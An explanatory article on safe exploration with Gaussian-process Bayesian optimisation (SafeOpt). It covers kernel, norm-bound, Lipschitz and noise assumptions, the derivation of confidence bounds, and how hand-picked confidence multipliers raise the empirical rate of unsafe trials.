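# How Safe-Exploration Guarantees Depend on Kernels, Norm Bounds, Lipschitz Constants and Noise Assumptions

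## What a safe-exploration certificate says and what it assumes

Safe exploration means learning about an unknown system by experiment when some experiments would do damage. In robotics, a bad controller setting can crash the machine, and in medicine, a bad treatment setting can hurt the patient. Some algorithms pick the experiments one at a time and come with a proof that, with high probability, all of them are safe. Many of these algorithms are forms of Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to decide what to try next. The most popular is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* and tested on movie recommendations and on data from spinal cord stimulation in injured rats.

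The proof relies on assumptions about the unknown system, so the certificate is conditional. If those assumptions hold, the algorithm stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

### The task: tuning a controller without a crash

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tuned the flight controller of a small quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. In their simplest experiment, the controller had two adjustable numbers, called gains. One set how hard the vehicle corrected a position error, and the other set how strongly it damped its own speed. Each trial was a five-second flight in which the quadrotor had to move one metre sideways, and its performance was scored from the flight data. The team had no model of the manufacturer's on-board software or of the system's time delays, so they had to fly each pair of gains to learn its score. The range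 of gains they searched included values certain to cause a crash.

In general notation, x is a setting, D is the set of all settings under consideration, and f(x) is the performance of setting x. The function f is unknown. Trial number t returns a noisy measurement

yₜ = f(xₜ) + εₜ,

where εₜ is the noise. The user fixes a threshold h, and a setting is safe if f(x) ≥ h. The algorithm should find a setting with high performance, and every setting it tries on the way must be safe. That last demand separates the problem from ordinary constrained optimisation. As Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) explain in their review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, constrained methods may break the constraint during the search as long as the final answer respects it.

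"Safe" here refers to f(x), the value without noise, so a single measurement may fall below h without breaking the guarantee. It also refers only to the function that the user specified. In a second experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues defined safety by tracking error alone. The algorithm moved towards aggressive gains that scored well on that measure, and the team stopped the run after a serious crash. They then added a separate safety function that limited angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second, and the algorithm stopped expanding before it violated the constraints. The theory extends to several safety functions, but one function f with one threshold h is enough to show how it works.

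### The statistical model

SafeOpt models f with a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. A mean function, usually set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x′) together determine the GP. The kernel is a formula for how strongly the values at two settings are tied together. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−d(x, x′)² / 2ℓ²),

where d is the distance between the settings and ℓ is the length scale. Settings much closer than ℓ have nearly the same value under this model, and settings several ℓ apart have almost nothing to do with each other. For the quadrotor, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a rougher kernel, of the Matérn family, and set ℓ to 0.05 for both gains, on the view that a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a gain could alter performance greatly.

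After t trials, the GP has a posterior mean μₜ(x), its best estimate of f(x), and a posterior standard deviation σₜ(x), its uncertainty about that estimate:

μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

In these two formulas, yₜ is the list of all measurements so far, kₜ(x) lists the kernel values between x and the settings already tried, Kₜ is the table of kernel values among those settings, and I is the identity matrix. The regularisation λ is the noise variance that the user enters. With a single measurement y at x₁ and a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, the formulas simplify to μ₁(x) = k(x, x₁)·y/(1 + λ) and σ₁²(x) = 1 − k(x, x₁)²/(1 + λ). Near x₁, the estimate follows the measurement and the uncertainty is small, while far away the estimate returns to zero and the uncertainty to one. The formula for σ uses the locations of the measurements but not their values.

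Every kernel also generates a set of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The simplest members are weighted sums of kernel bumps,

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

and the remaining members are limits of such sums. The RKHS norm of a sum follows from its weights:

‖f‖ₖ² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

*Regret-Based (ε,δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes this norm as a measure of the smoothness of f with respect to the kernel. Size counts as well, and two inequalities make both parts visible:

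|f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ₖ · √k(x, x)

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ₖ · √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′))

If a kernel has k(x, x) = 1 and two settings are so close that k(x, x′) = 0.98, the square root in the second line is 0.2. A function that changes by 2 between these settings must then have a norm of at least 10, even if its values always stay between −1 and 1. The user asserts that ‖f‖ₖ is at most B, the norm bound.

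The Lipschitz constant L limits the steepness of f directly, with no kernel involved:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for all x and x′ in D.

This inequality holds for any constant at least as large as the steepest slope of f, so it still holds if the user overestimates that slope.

The standard condition on the noise is that it be conditionally sub-Gaussian with constant R:

E[exp(νεₜ) | the past] ≤ exp(ν²R²/2) for every real number ν.

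This condition requires the noise to average zero and to have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R, so an error larger than 4R has a probability below one in a thousand. The condition refers to the past because the algorithm uses earlier noisy results to choose xₜ, and the noise must meet these requirements whatever those results were. Many distributions satisfy the condition, including noise that averages zero and never exceeds R in size. The Gaussian with standard deviation R is the limiting case, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) calls its tails the heaviest admissible.

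### One step of SafeOpt

SafeOpt starts from a seed set S₀ of settings that the user already knows to be safe. For the quadrotor this was a single pair of gains that flew stably but badly. At step t the algorithm forms an error band around its current estimate,

μₜ₋₁(x) ± βₜ σₜ₋₁(x),

where βₜ is the confidence multiplier, a factor that grows with B, with R and with the confidence the user demands. It intersects this band with all earlier ones, so that the band can only shrink. The bottom of the result is the lower confidence value, lowerₜ(x), and the top is upperₜ(x). Then the algorithm goes through every x in the current safe set and adds each setting x′ for which

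lowerₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The value f(x) is at least lowerₜ(x), and between x and x′ the function can fall by at most L times the distance between them. If lowerₜ(x) minus this maximum fall is at least h, then x′ is safe.

A made-up example shows the size of such a step. Suppose there is one gain, a squared exponential kernel with ℓ = 0.5, λ = 0.01, h = 0, L = 4 and β = 6. The first trial, at the only seed x₁, returns 1.5. Then μ₁(x₁) = 1.5/1.01 ≈ 1.49 and σ₁(x₁) ≈ 0.10, so the lower confidence value at x₁ is about 0.89. Dividing by L gives a radius of 0.22, and every gain within that distance of x₁ joins the safe set.

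The algorithm then chooses its next trial from the enlarged set. The candidates are possible maximisers, whose upper value is at least as high as the best lower value anywhere in the safe set, and possible expanders, where a good result could certify new settings as safe. The algorithm picks the candidate with the widest band. Early on, this is usually a setting at the edge of the safe set, where the model is least certain. A measurement well above h there pushes the edge outwards. If the measurement is close to h, it leaves no margin for certifying settings farther away, and the set stops growing in that direction.

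An algorithm of this kind can miss the best setting. If a region of excellent gains lies beyond a wide stretch of gains that crash the vehicle, the algorithm cannot reach it by safe steps. Sui and colleagues therefore use as their benchmark the best setting that a safe algorithm could reach from S₀ if it learned f only up to a small error ε. They prove that after a finite number of trials, SafeOpt identifies a setting whose value of f is within ε of the benchmark's.

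### The certificate and its premises

The original theorem covers a finite set D, assumes noise with a fixed bound, and uses B to bound the squared norm. Later work assumes sub-Gaussian noise and bounds the norm itself. In that later form, the safety half of the theorem is as follows.

*Suppose that f(x) ≥ h for every x in a non-empty seed set S₀; that f lies in the RKHS of the kernel k used in the GP; that ‖f‖ₖ ≤ B; that f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L; and that the noise is conditionally sub-Gaussian with constant R. Choose the multipliers βₜ to match B, R and δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, f(xₜ) ≥ h for all t ≥ 1.*

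Most of the difficulty lies in showing that the error band is a uniform confidence bound, meaning that it contains f at all settings and all times at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Given such a band, the safety argument of Berkenkamp and colleagues fits on one line. If the algorithm has added x′ because of some x in the safe set, then

h ≤ lowerₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≤ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≤ f(x′).

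The first inequality is the rule for adding x′. The second holds because f lies inside the band, and the third because f is Lipschitz continuous. Each premise does its work at a definite place in this argument:

| Premise | What the user asserts | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe starting point | f(x) ≥ h for every x in S₀, and S₀ is not empty | The first trial, before there are any data |
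| Kernel k | f lies in the RKHS of the k entered in the GP formulas | The band contains f |
| Norm bound B | ‖f‖ₖ ≤ B | The band contains f: B enters βₜ |
| Noise constant R | The noise is conditionally sub-Gaussian with constant R | The band contains f: R enters βₜ |
| Lipschitz constant L | f changes by at most L per unit of distance | The step from x to x′ |

Some assumptions of this kind are unavoidable, because an arbitrary function could be safe at every setting tried so far and disastrous at the next, however close. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues that, for systems that change state over time, nobody can certify any policy as safe without structural assumptions on the unknown dynamics. Its assumptions closely resemble SafeOpt's. The user supplies a prior model of the dynamics, a kernel and a number B, and the prior model's error must have an RKHS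 norm of at most B. Instead of a safe seed, the paper assumes that at least one policy stays within the safety limit, with some margin, under every dynamics function that the bound allows.

### Versions without a Lipschitz constant

The error band already covers settings that the algorithm has never tried, so it can certify them without help from L. Sui and colleagues note that one can accept x′ whenever its own lower value is at least h, and that in practice this test can replace the Lipschitz rule entirely. Berkenkamp and colleagues did so on the quadrotor. They found a suitable L hard to specify, and the kernel already encodes how smooth f should be. Their safe set is

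Sₜ = S₀ together with every x for which lowerₜ(x) ≥ h.

The safety proof becomes even shorter, since f(x) ≥ lowerₜ(x) ≥ h wherever the band holds. But Berkenkamp and colleagues no longer prove the other half of the theorem, that the algorithm explores everything it could safely reach. In the made-up example, this rule certifies the gains within about 0.11 of x₁, half the radius that L = 4 allowed. With a larger L or a longer length scale, this rule could certify the larger radius.

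Another variant, in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), keeps the stepping rule but derives the limit on steepness from the RKHS norm and the kernel, using the second of the two norm inequalities given earlier. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, instead describe an algorithm that keeps L, assumes bounded noise and needs no B for safety.

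### What δ covers

The number δ is an upper bound on the probability that at least one trial in the whole run is unsafe. With δ = 0.05, the certificate guarantees at least a 95 per cent chance of a run with no unsafe trial, however long the run. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) explains that the probability concerns the process that generates the data, while f is fixed. Suppose the same quadrotor were tuned many times from the same starting gains, with fresh measurement noise each time. If the premises hold, at most about one run in twenty would contain an unsafe trial. In the remaining runs, noise may still cause errors in the algorithm's estimate of f, but never by more than the width of the band.

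Because f is fixed, the guarantee does not require it to be a typical function. As Berkenkamp and colleagues point out, an adversary could choose f, and the error band would still contain f with the same probability as long as the norm of f was at most B.

The failure probability δ does not account for doubt about the premises. If the true norm is 12 and the user has entered B = 10, the theorem does not apply to that quadrotor, and no probability of safety follows from it. Making δ smaller widens the band against unlucky noise but does not affect whether ‖f‖ₖ ≤ 10. The user has to judge from knowledge of the machine how likely the premises are to all be true. If the user puts that probability at 80 per cent, a certificate with δ = 0.05 implies only that the run will be safe with probability at least 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 per cent.

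## How the confidence bound is derived

The certificate rests on an error band that contains f, and the proof that it does so uses the kernel k, the norm bound B and the noise constant R. The claim is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x) for every setting x and after every trial,

where

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

These formulas omit the subscript t, but μ, σ, K and β all change from trial to trial. The determinant, written det, is a single number computed from a square table such as K. The first term of β accounts for the uncertainty about f that remains after the measurements, and the second accounts for the noise.

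### Splitting the error in two

The GP's estimate at x is a weighted sum of the measurements. If w(x) = (K + λI)⁻¹k(x), the formula for the posterior mean becomes

μ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) yᵢ.

The weights follow from the kernel, from λ and from the locations of the trials. Each measurement is the true value plus noise, yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, so the error splits:

f(x) − μ(x) = [f(x) − Σᵢ wᵢ(x) f(xᵢ)] − Σᵢ wᵢ(x) εᵢ.

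The bracketed term is the error that would remain if the measurements had no noise. It arises because the algorithm has measured f only at the settings it tried, and because λ shrinks the estimate slightly towards zero even there. The last sum is the error that noise adds. The size of the total error is at most the sizes of these two terms added together, so the proof can bound each term separately.

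### The part due to the unseen function

The RKHS has an inner product, from which its norm comes. For two sums of kernel bumps, f = Σᵢ αᵢ k(·, xᵢ) and g = Σⱼ bⱼ k(·, zⱼ), it is

⟨f, g⟩ = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ bⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ).

If g is the single bump k(·, x), this double sum reduces to Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x), which is f(x). Hence ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩ = f(x) for every f in the RKHS. This is the reproducing property. The proof needs the kernel premise here, because if f lies outside the RKHS of the chosen k, the inner product is undefined and the argument cannot start.

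With the reproducing property, the bracket becomes an inner product of f with a known function:

f(x) − Σᵢ wᵢ(x) f(xᵢ) = ⟨f, k(·, x) − Σᵢ wᵢ(x) k(·, xᵢ)⟩.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that an inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms. The first of these norms is ‖f‖ₖ, and the user has asserted that it is at most B. This is the only place where B enters. The second norm contains nothing unknown. It measures how badly the bumps at the tried settings imitate a bump at x, and its square works out as

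k(x, x) − 2w(x)ᵀk(x) + w(x)ᵀK w(x) = σ²(x) − λ‖w(x)‖²,

where ‖w(x)‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Molodchyk, Teutsch and Faulwasser (2024), in *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression*, write the calculation out line by line. The classical derivation gives up the subtracted term at this point and keeps the simpler statement that the bracket is at most B·σ(x). So far the argument has not used any probability.

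### The part due to noise

A second use of Cauchy–Schwarz separates the setting x from the noise:

|Σᵢ wᵢ(x) εᵢ| ≤ (σ(x)/√λ) · √S, where S = εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε.

The number S summarises all the noise so far and does not depend on x. One upper limit on S therefore covers every setting in D at once, even if D is infinite.

That limit would be easy to find if the settings were fixed in advance, but a safe-exploration algorithm uses its earlier results to choose the next trial. If an algorithm repeats one measurement until the running average is high enough and then moves on, the final average will be too high on average, even though each single measurement was unbiased. A valid limit on S has to hold however the algorithm uses past results to choose its trials, and it has to hold after every trial of the run. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) proved an inequality that meets both requirements.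 Statisticians call it self-normalised because it scales the accumulated noise by the amount of data collected.

A gambler who bets on the noise makes the proof easier to follow. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and a fixed function g. Before trial i, the gambler knows xᵢ but not εᵢ, and the trial then multiplies the wealth by

exp(g(xᵢ)εᵢ/R − g(xᵢ)²/2).

The sub-Gaussian condition, with ν = g(xᵢ)/R, guarantees that this factor averages at most 1 whatever happened before. The wealth therefore cannot grow on average, regardless of the settings the algorithm chooses. R enters the derivation through this condition.

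The next step spreads the initial wealth over many gamblers, each with a different g, in the proportions of a GP with kernel k/λ. This GP is only a device for combining bets, and nothing in the proof supposes that f came from one. The combined wealth is a Gaussian integral with a closed form:

G = det(I + K/λ)^(−1/2) · exp(S/(2R²)).

G starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average. The probability that such a quantity ever exceeds 1/δ, at any time in an endless run, is at most δ. Solving G ≤ 1/δ for S gives

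S ≤ R² (ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

Substituting this limit into the inequality for the noise sum and adding B·σ(x) for the bracketed term gives βσ(x), with the β stated at the start. The failure probability δ enters only in the last step of the gambling argument.

### How the formula reached its present form

Half of ln det(I + K/λ) is the information gain, which measures how much the trials so far reduce uncertainty about f under the GP model. A trial far from all earlier ones raises it most, and repeating an old trial adds little. The older bounds replaced it with the maximum information gain γₜ, the largest value possible for any choice of t settings.

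Srinivas, Krause, Kakade and Seeger gave the first bound of this type in 2010, as Theorem 6 of their paper on GP optimisation. Its multiplier is

√(2B² + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ)),

and the original SafeOpt paper took its band from there. Sources disagree about the noise it allows. Fiedler and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on safety, describe the theorem as a result for bounded noise, whereas Abbasi-Yadkori objected that one lemma in its proof uses the explicit Gaussian density and so covers only Gaussian noise.

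Chowdhury and Gopalan improved the bound greatly in 2017. For sub-Gaussian noise and λ ≥ 1 they obtained

βₜ = B + R√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

The condition on λ is less restrictive than it looks, because the user can rescale the kernel. The kernel 100k with λ = 1 produces the same estimate as k with λ = 0.01, and the norm of f shrinks by a factor of ten. The bound became standard in analyses of SafeOpt-type algorithms. Its weakness is its dependence on γₜ. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) point out in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* that theorists know how fast γₜ grows for common kernels, but that a growth rate does not give an engineer a number to put into a controller.

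Their remedy was to follow Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof and stop before the determinant gives way to γₜ. The user already has the data when the band is needed, so the user can compute the determinant of the actual K. In the notation used here, the resulting noise term is

(R/√λ) · √(ln det((λ̄/λ)K + λ̄I) + 2 ln(1/δ)), with λ̄ = max{1, λ}.

For λ up to 1, this equals the β at the start of this section. For larger λ, Fiedler and colleagues judge the difference negligible in practice. They also found that the slightly better formula follows from two results in Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 doctoral thesis, five years before Chowdhury and Gopalan. Machine-learning researchers had seldom used it, and Whitehouse and colleagues rediscovered it in 2023.

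### Twenty measurements

Suppose k(x, x) = 1 and an algorithm has tried 20 settings so far apart that the kernel values between them are practically zero, so K ≈ I. Let λ = 0.01, R = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and B = 10.

The determinant of I + K/λ is 101²⁰, and its logarithm is 92.3. Adding 2 ln(1/δ) = 9.2 gives 101.5, whose square root is 10.1. Since R/√λ = 1, β ≈ 20.1. At a setting the algorithm has measured, σ ≈ 0.0995, so the band extends about 2.0 on either side of the estimate, although the measurement noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.1.

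If the twentieth trial returned 1.5 and the threshold is h = 0, the measurement is fifteen noise standard deviations above the threshold. The lower end of the band is still about −0.5, so the band does not certify the setting as safe. Because bands can be this wide, many implementations instead set β to a small fixed number such as 2.

The two parts contribute almost equally to the half-width, with 0.995 from the unseen function and 1.003 from the noise. The actual noise error at the measured setting is only ε₁/1.01, because the other 19 measurements have almost no weight there. But S sums the squares of all twenty errors, and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound covers the case where they all affect this one setting. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation R, covering that case multiplies the typical error by about √20, or 4.5. The probability bound on S multiplies it by about another 2.3.

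The bound depends heavily on where the trials are placed. If the algorithm had run all 20 trials at one setting, the logarithm of the determinant would be only 7.6, β would be 14.1 and the half-width there would be about 0.32. Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula, after the rescaling, gives the equivalent of β ≈ 20.2 in both cases, provided D has room for 20 well-separated settings, because γₜ depends on the number of trials and not on their placement. The half-width at the repeated setting would then be 0.45. The 2010 formula gives a multiplier of nearly 2,500, and so a half-width of about 245 at a setting measured once, although B already limits the function to values between −10 and 10.

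A large β need not mean a wide band, because σ(x) also depends on λ. The proof works for any λ the user fixes before the run. With λ = 0.0001 in the example of 20 separate settings, β rises to about 149 but σ falls to 0.01, so the half-width shrinks to 1.5. Fiedler and colleagues noted in 2021 that the theorem does not tie λ to the true noise variance, and that the best choice of λ is unclear.

It is worth checking the determinant when copying β from a paper. Fiedler and colleagues' 2024 paper prints the thesis's formula as √(2 ln((1/δ) · det(I + K/λ))), omitting the square root of the determinant. The paper's own comparison with the 2021 formula works only with that root included. The error is on the cautious side, raising β from 20.1 to 23.9. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* includes the square root in its appendix but uses one symbol for two quantities. Its GP formulas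 set λ to the square of the noise constant, while its formula for β sets λ to the noise constant itself. Read literally, with R = 0.1, the formula gives β ≈ 12.4 in the example, which is less than the theorem requires.

### Bounding the two parts separately

The classical derivation threw away the term λ‖w(x)‖² in the part due to the unseen function. At a measured setting in the example, σ² is 0.00990 and the discarded term is 0.00980, so nearly everything cancels. Keeping the term reduces the function part from 0.995 to

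10 · √(0.00990099 − 0.00980296) ≈ 0.10.

A direct calculation confirms this value. Without noise, the estimate at x₁ would be f(x₁)/1.01, which differs from f(x₁) by about one per cent. Since |f(x₁)| is at most 10, the error is at most 0.10.

Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, make this separation the basis of their Lemma 3.1. According to the lemma, one may take any function that limits the noise sum |Σᵢ wᵢ(x)εᵢ| at all settings and times with probability at least 1 − δ, and add it to

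B · √(σ²(x) − λ‖w(x)‖²).

The result is a valid error band with the same δ. The lemma does not specify which noise bound to use, and the paper gives several, including some for noise that is not sub-Gaussian.

The new function part involves no probability, so it holds however the algorithm picked its settings. The user can therefore combine it with the self-normalised noise bound and keep the whole certificate. In the example, the half-width at a measured setting falls from 2.0 to 1.1. If all 20 trials went to one setting, it falls from 0.32 to 0.10, because the function part made up most of the old band there. The user needs no new assumption and computes only one extra number from the same table K.

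The remaining 1.0 comes from the noise part, and here the available improvements ask for something in return. Fiedler and colleagues already had a second bound in 2021 for settings and noise that are independent of each other. It limits the noise sum by

R‖w(x)‖ · √(t + 2√t · √(ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The factor ‖w(x)‖ is small wherever the measurements have little influence on the estimate. Far from all 20 trials, the weights and the true noise error are both nearly zero, yet the standard band still adds 10.1 for noise on top of 10 for the function. The 2021 bound adds almost nothing there, but its √t makes it worsen as data accumulate.

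Molodchyk and colleagues go further and apply a tail inequality straight to the noise sum at one given setting. Their bound, which takes its name from Wiener kernel regression, is

B · √(σ²(x) − λ‖w(x)‖²) + √(2 ln(2/δ)) · R‖w(x)‖.

The factor √(2 ln(2/δ)) is 3.3 for δ = 0.01 and does not grow with the number of trials. This band is provably narrower than the thesis's band whenever det(I + K/λ) exceeds 4, and narrower than the second 2021 bound once there are two measurements. Both conditions are easy to meet. The proof assumes independent Gaussian or sub-Gaussian noise, and the stated probability holds for each setting separately.

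| Bound | What it covers | Half-width at a measured setting | Half-width far from all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| β σ(x), with the determinant | All settings and times, settings chosen from earlier results | 2.0 | 20.1 |
| Separate function part, same noise part | All settings and times, settings chosen from earlier results | 1.1 | 20.1 |
| Second bound of Fiedler and colleagues | All settings after a fixed number of trials, settings independent of the noise | 1.7 | 10 |
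| Wiener-kernel bound of Molodchyk and colleagues | One setting after a fixed number of trials, settings independent of the noise | 0.42 | 10 |

SafeOpt needs a confidence band that holds at all settings simultaneously. If each of a thousand settings has a one per cent chance of lying outside its band, an algorithm that searches for safe settings will tend to pick those that wrongly look safe. Teutsch and colleagues therefore apply the tail inequality at every point of a grid, divide δ among the grid points and trials, and use the continuity of the kernel to cover the settings in between. The factor on ‖w(x)‖ then grows only with the square root of a logarithm of the number of grid points and trials. The kernel must also be Hölder continuous, as most common kernels are.

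They tested the bounds on up to 1,000 measurements at random settings, with B = 5 and δ = 0.001, and compared the total area of the bands. Their sub-Gaussian band was smaller than the thesis's in every scenario, and the advantage grew with the number of adjustable inputs. With few measurements, the 2021 bound sometimes gave a band up to 7.5 per cent smaller than theirs, but it lost this advantage as its √t grew.

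The theory covers settings that do not depend on the noise, such as random ones. The paper states in a footnote that, unlike the older work, it treats the settings as fixed. In a run of SafeOpt, the weights wᵢ(x) depend on earlier noise, so a tail inequality for fixed weights no longer applies to the noise sum. The self-normalised inequality is designed to handle this dependence.

The same gap affects the evidence for the Wiener-kernel bound. Molodchyk and colleagues ran a safe optimiser 100 times for 100 steps each on a cubic function of one variable, with noise of standard deviation 1. With their bound, the safe region stopped growing after about 20 steps. With the thesis's bound and the second bound of 2021, it grew more slowly and ended smaller, and the accumulated shortfall in performance was 117 per cent and 210 per cent higher, respectively. But the optimiser chose each setting from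 earlier results, and only the thesis's bound had a proof that covered such adaptive choices, which partly explains its width. Molodchyk and colleagues leave the extension of their bound to adaptive choices to future work. They also took B = 3 from a fit to the true function, which a real user would not know.

A better proof may be unable to remove all of that extra width. In *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates* (2023), Lattimore proved that, in a continuous-time version of the problem, nobody can improve on the self-normalised bound in general if the settings may depend on earlier noise. His result concerns the noise part, so it doesn't affect the reduction in the function part from 0.995 to 0.10. It also concerns the worst way of choosing settings, whereas SafeOpt follows one particular rule, and a proof that used the details of this rule might still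 justify a narrower band.

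## Hand-picked confidence multipliers and what they cost

The proved β often makes the error band so wide that the algorithm cannot explore, and most people who have run SafeOpt have replaced it with a constant. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used β = 2 and gave no derivation. Fiedler and colleagues (2024) report that Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) also used 2, in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, that Helwa and colleagues (2019) and Baumann and colleagues (2021) used 3, and that Sukhija and colleagues (2023) used 4. Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that computed β from a theorem. The original SafeOpt paper does not report its exact settings, but they infer from its descriptions that it also used a rule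 of thumb.

These constants are not always comparable. Turchetta and colleagues write their band as μ ± √β σ, so a β of 2 in their notation is a multiplier of about 1.4 in the notation used here. The list does not specify which notation it uses.

### Why a constant replaced the formula

Fiedler and colleagues suggest two reasons in their 2025 summary: the large numerical constants in the 2010 bound and the difficulty of evaluating the 2017 one. Neither applies to the version with the determinant, but width is still a problem because even the computable β can be several times larger than 2.

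How far the proved β exceeds the hand-picked values depends mainly on the norm. In 2021 Fiedler and colleagues computed β for functions of norm 2 after 50 measurements and got values from 4.2 to 5.0, for failure probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.0001. They concluded that these were roughly in the range of the usual hand-picked constants. But their 2021 formula lacks a factor of 1/√λ that their 2024 paper includes, and the later formula gives larger values when λ is below 1. For a function of norm 10, β is at least 10 whatever the noise.

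A multiplier of 2 is too small for the theorem even if the norm is zero. If the user sets λ = R², the usual choice for Gaussian noise, the noise term of β is at least √(2 ln(1/δ)) even before the first measurement. This lower bound is 3.0 for δ = 0.01, and it falls to 2 only if the user accepts a failure probability of 13.5 per cent. The proved β also grows as data accumulate. With B = 10 and the noise values of the earlier example, it is 13.7 after one trial and 20.1 after twenty well-separated ones, so a constant multiplier falls further below it during the run.

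The theorem no longer supports the claim of safety when β is set to 2, though the band may still hold, since the theorem gives a sufficient width and not a necessary one. Fiedler and colleagues add that nobody has a principled way to derive such a constant from properties of the machine.

### What two standard deviations cover

A band of two standard deviations is a pointwise Bayesian interval if f is a random draw from the GP and the noise is Gaussian with variance λ. Given the data, f(x) at any one setting x then has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). It lies within 2σ(x) of the mean with probability 95.4 per cent, and below the band with probability 2.3 per cent. These probabilities apply to one setting after one set of measurements, and they refer to functions drawn from the prior.

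SafeOpt needs the band to hold at many settings at once. If twenty settings are so far apart that the model treats them as independent, the chance that f lies below the band at one or more of them is 37 per cent, even when every assumption of the model is true. The algorithm also rechecks the band after each trial, so it has more opportunities to certify a setting by mistake.

The certificate also concerns a fixed function, for which the 95 per cent may not apply even at a single setting. In the made-up example with one gain and a threshold of 0, the band alone certified the gains within 0.11 of the seed when β was 6, and with β = 2 it certifies those within 0.33. Suppose f has norm 10 and a true value of 1.5 at the seed. The norm bound then allows f to be as low as −4.7 at the edge of that wider region. If f is that function, nearly every run will certify unsafe gains, because fresh measurement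 noise makes little difference.

### How often the band fails

Fiedler and colleagues tested β = 2 on functions whose norm they knew. They generated 100 functions on the interval from 0 to 1, each with norm 10 under a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of about 0.14. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 measurements at random settings, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The GP used the true kernel and noise variance, so only β was wrong. They then checked on a fine grid whether the confidence band contained the whole function.

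On average, the band missed some part of the function in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the largest value possible with that average, about 4,450. The band must therefore contain some functions in almost every data set and miss others in almost every one.

The 2024 preprint by Fiedler and colleagues reports the same result but describes a different set-up, in which the functions and the checking grid run from −2 to 2 while the measurements lie between 0 and 1. If that description is correct, some of the failures probably occurred where there were no data.

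### How often the algorithm fails

A band failure leads to an unsafe trial only if the algorithm acts on it, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran the algorithms. They ran each one 10,000 times on each of 100 functions of norm 10 from a squared exponential kernel, for a million runs per algorithm. Each run started from two safe settings. They placed the threshold slightly below each function's average value, so that some settings were safe and others were not, and set L to 1.1 times the steepest slope they found on a fine grid.

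They compared SafeOpt with β = 2 to Real-β-SafeOpt, which is the 2015 algorithm with β recomputed from the determinant after every trial. They claim no new theory, since both the algorithm and the bound already existed, but they know of nobody who had run the two together. They ran Real-β-SafeOpt with δ = 0.01 and three values of B, one too small, one correct and one too large. The last row of the table is their Lipschitz-only method, LoSBO, which certifies settings using L and a limit on the noise, and uses β only to choose among them.

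| Algorithm | Runs that never started (%) | Runs with a safety violation, average over functions (%) | Runs with a safety violation, worst function (%) | Final performance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93 | 3.95 | 28.62 | 88.75 |
| Real-β, B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.16 | 0.859 | 13.38 | 88.76 |
| Real-β, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40 | 0 | 0 | 82.45 |
| Real-β, B = 20 (too large) | 68.34 | 0 | 0 | 76.69 |
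| LoSBO, β = 2 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 | 90.90 |

Final performance measures how good the algorithm's final recommended setting is. A score of 0 means the setting's value equals the safety threshold, and 100 means it equals the true maximum.

The figure people often quote from this work, 28.6 per cent, is the failure rate on one function, which the team selected because it produced many violations. Over all 100 functions, β = 2 led to an unsafe trial in 3.95 per cent of runs, so 28.6 per cent is not the usual failure rate of SafeOpt with β = 2. Choosing the worst function is still legitimate here, because the certificate is supposed to limit the failure rate to at most 1 per cent for every function of norm 10 or less, and 2,862 failures in 10,000 runs cannot be due to chance. No function failed in more than 28.62 per cent of runs, so at least 14 of the 100 must have had violations to produce the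 3.95 per cent average.

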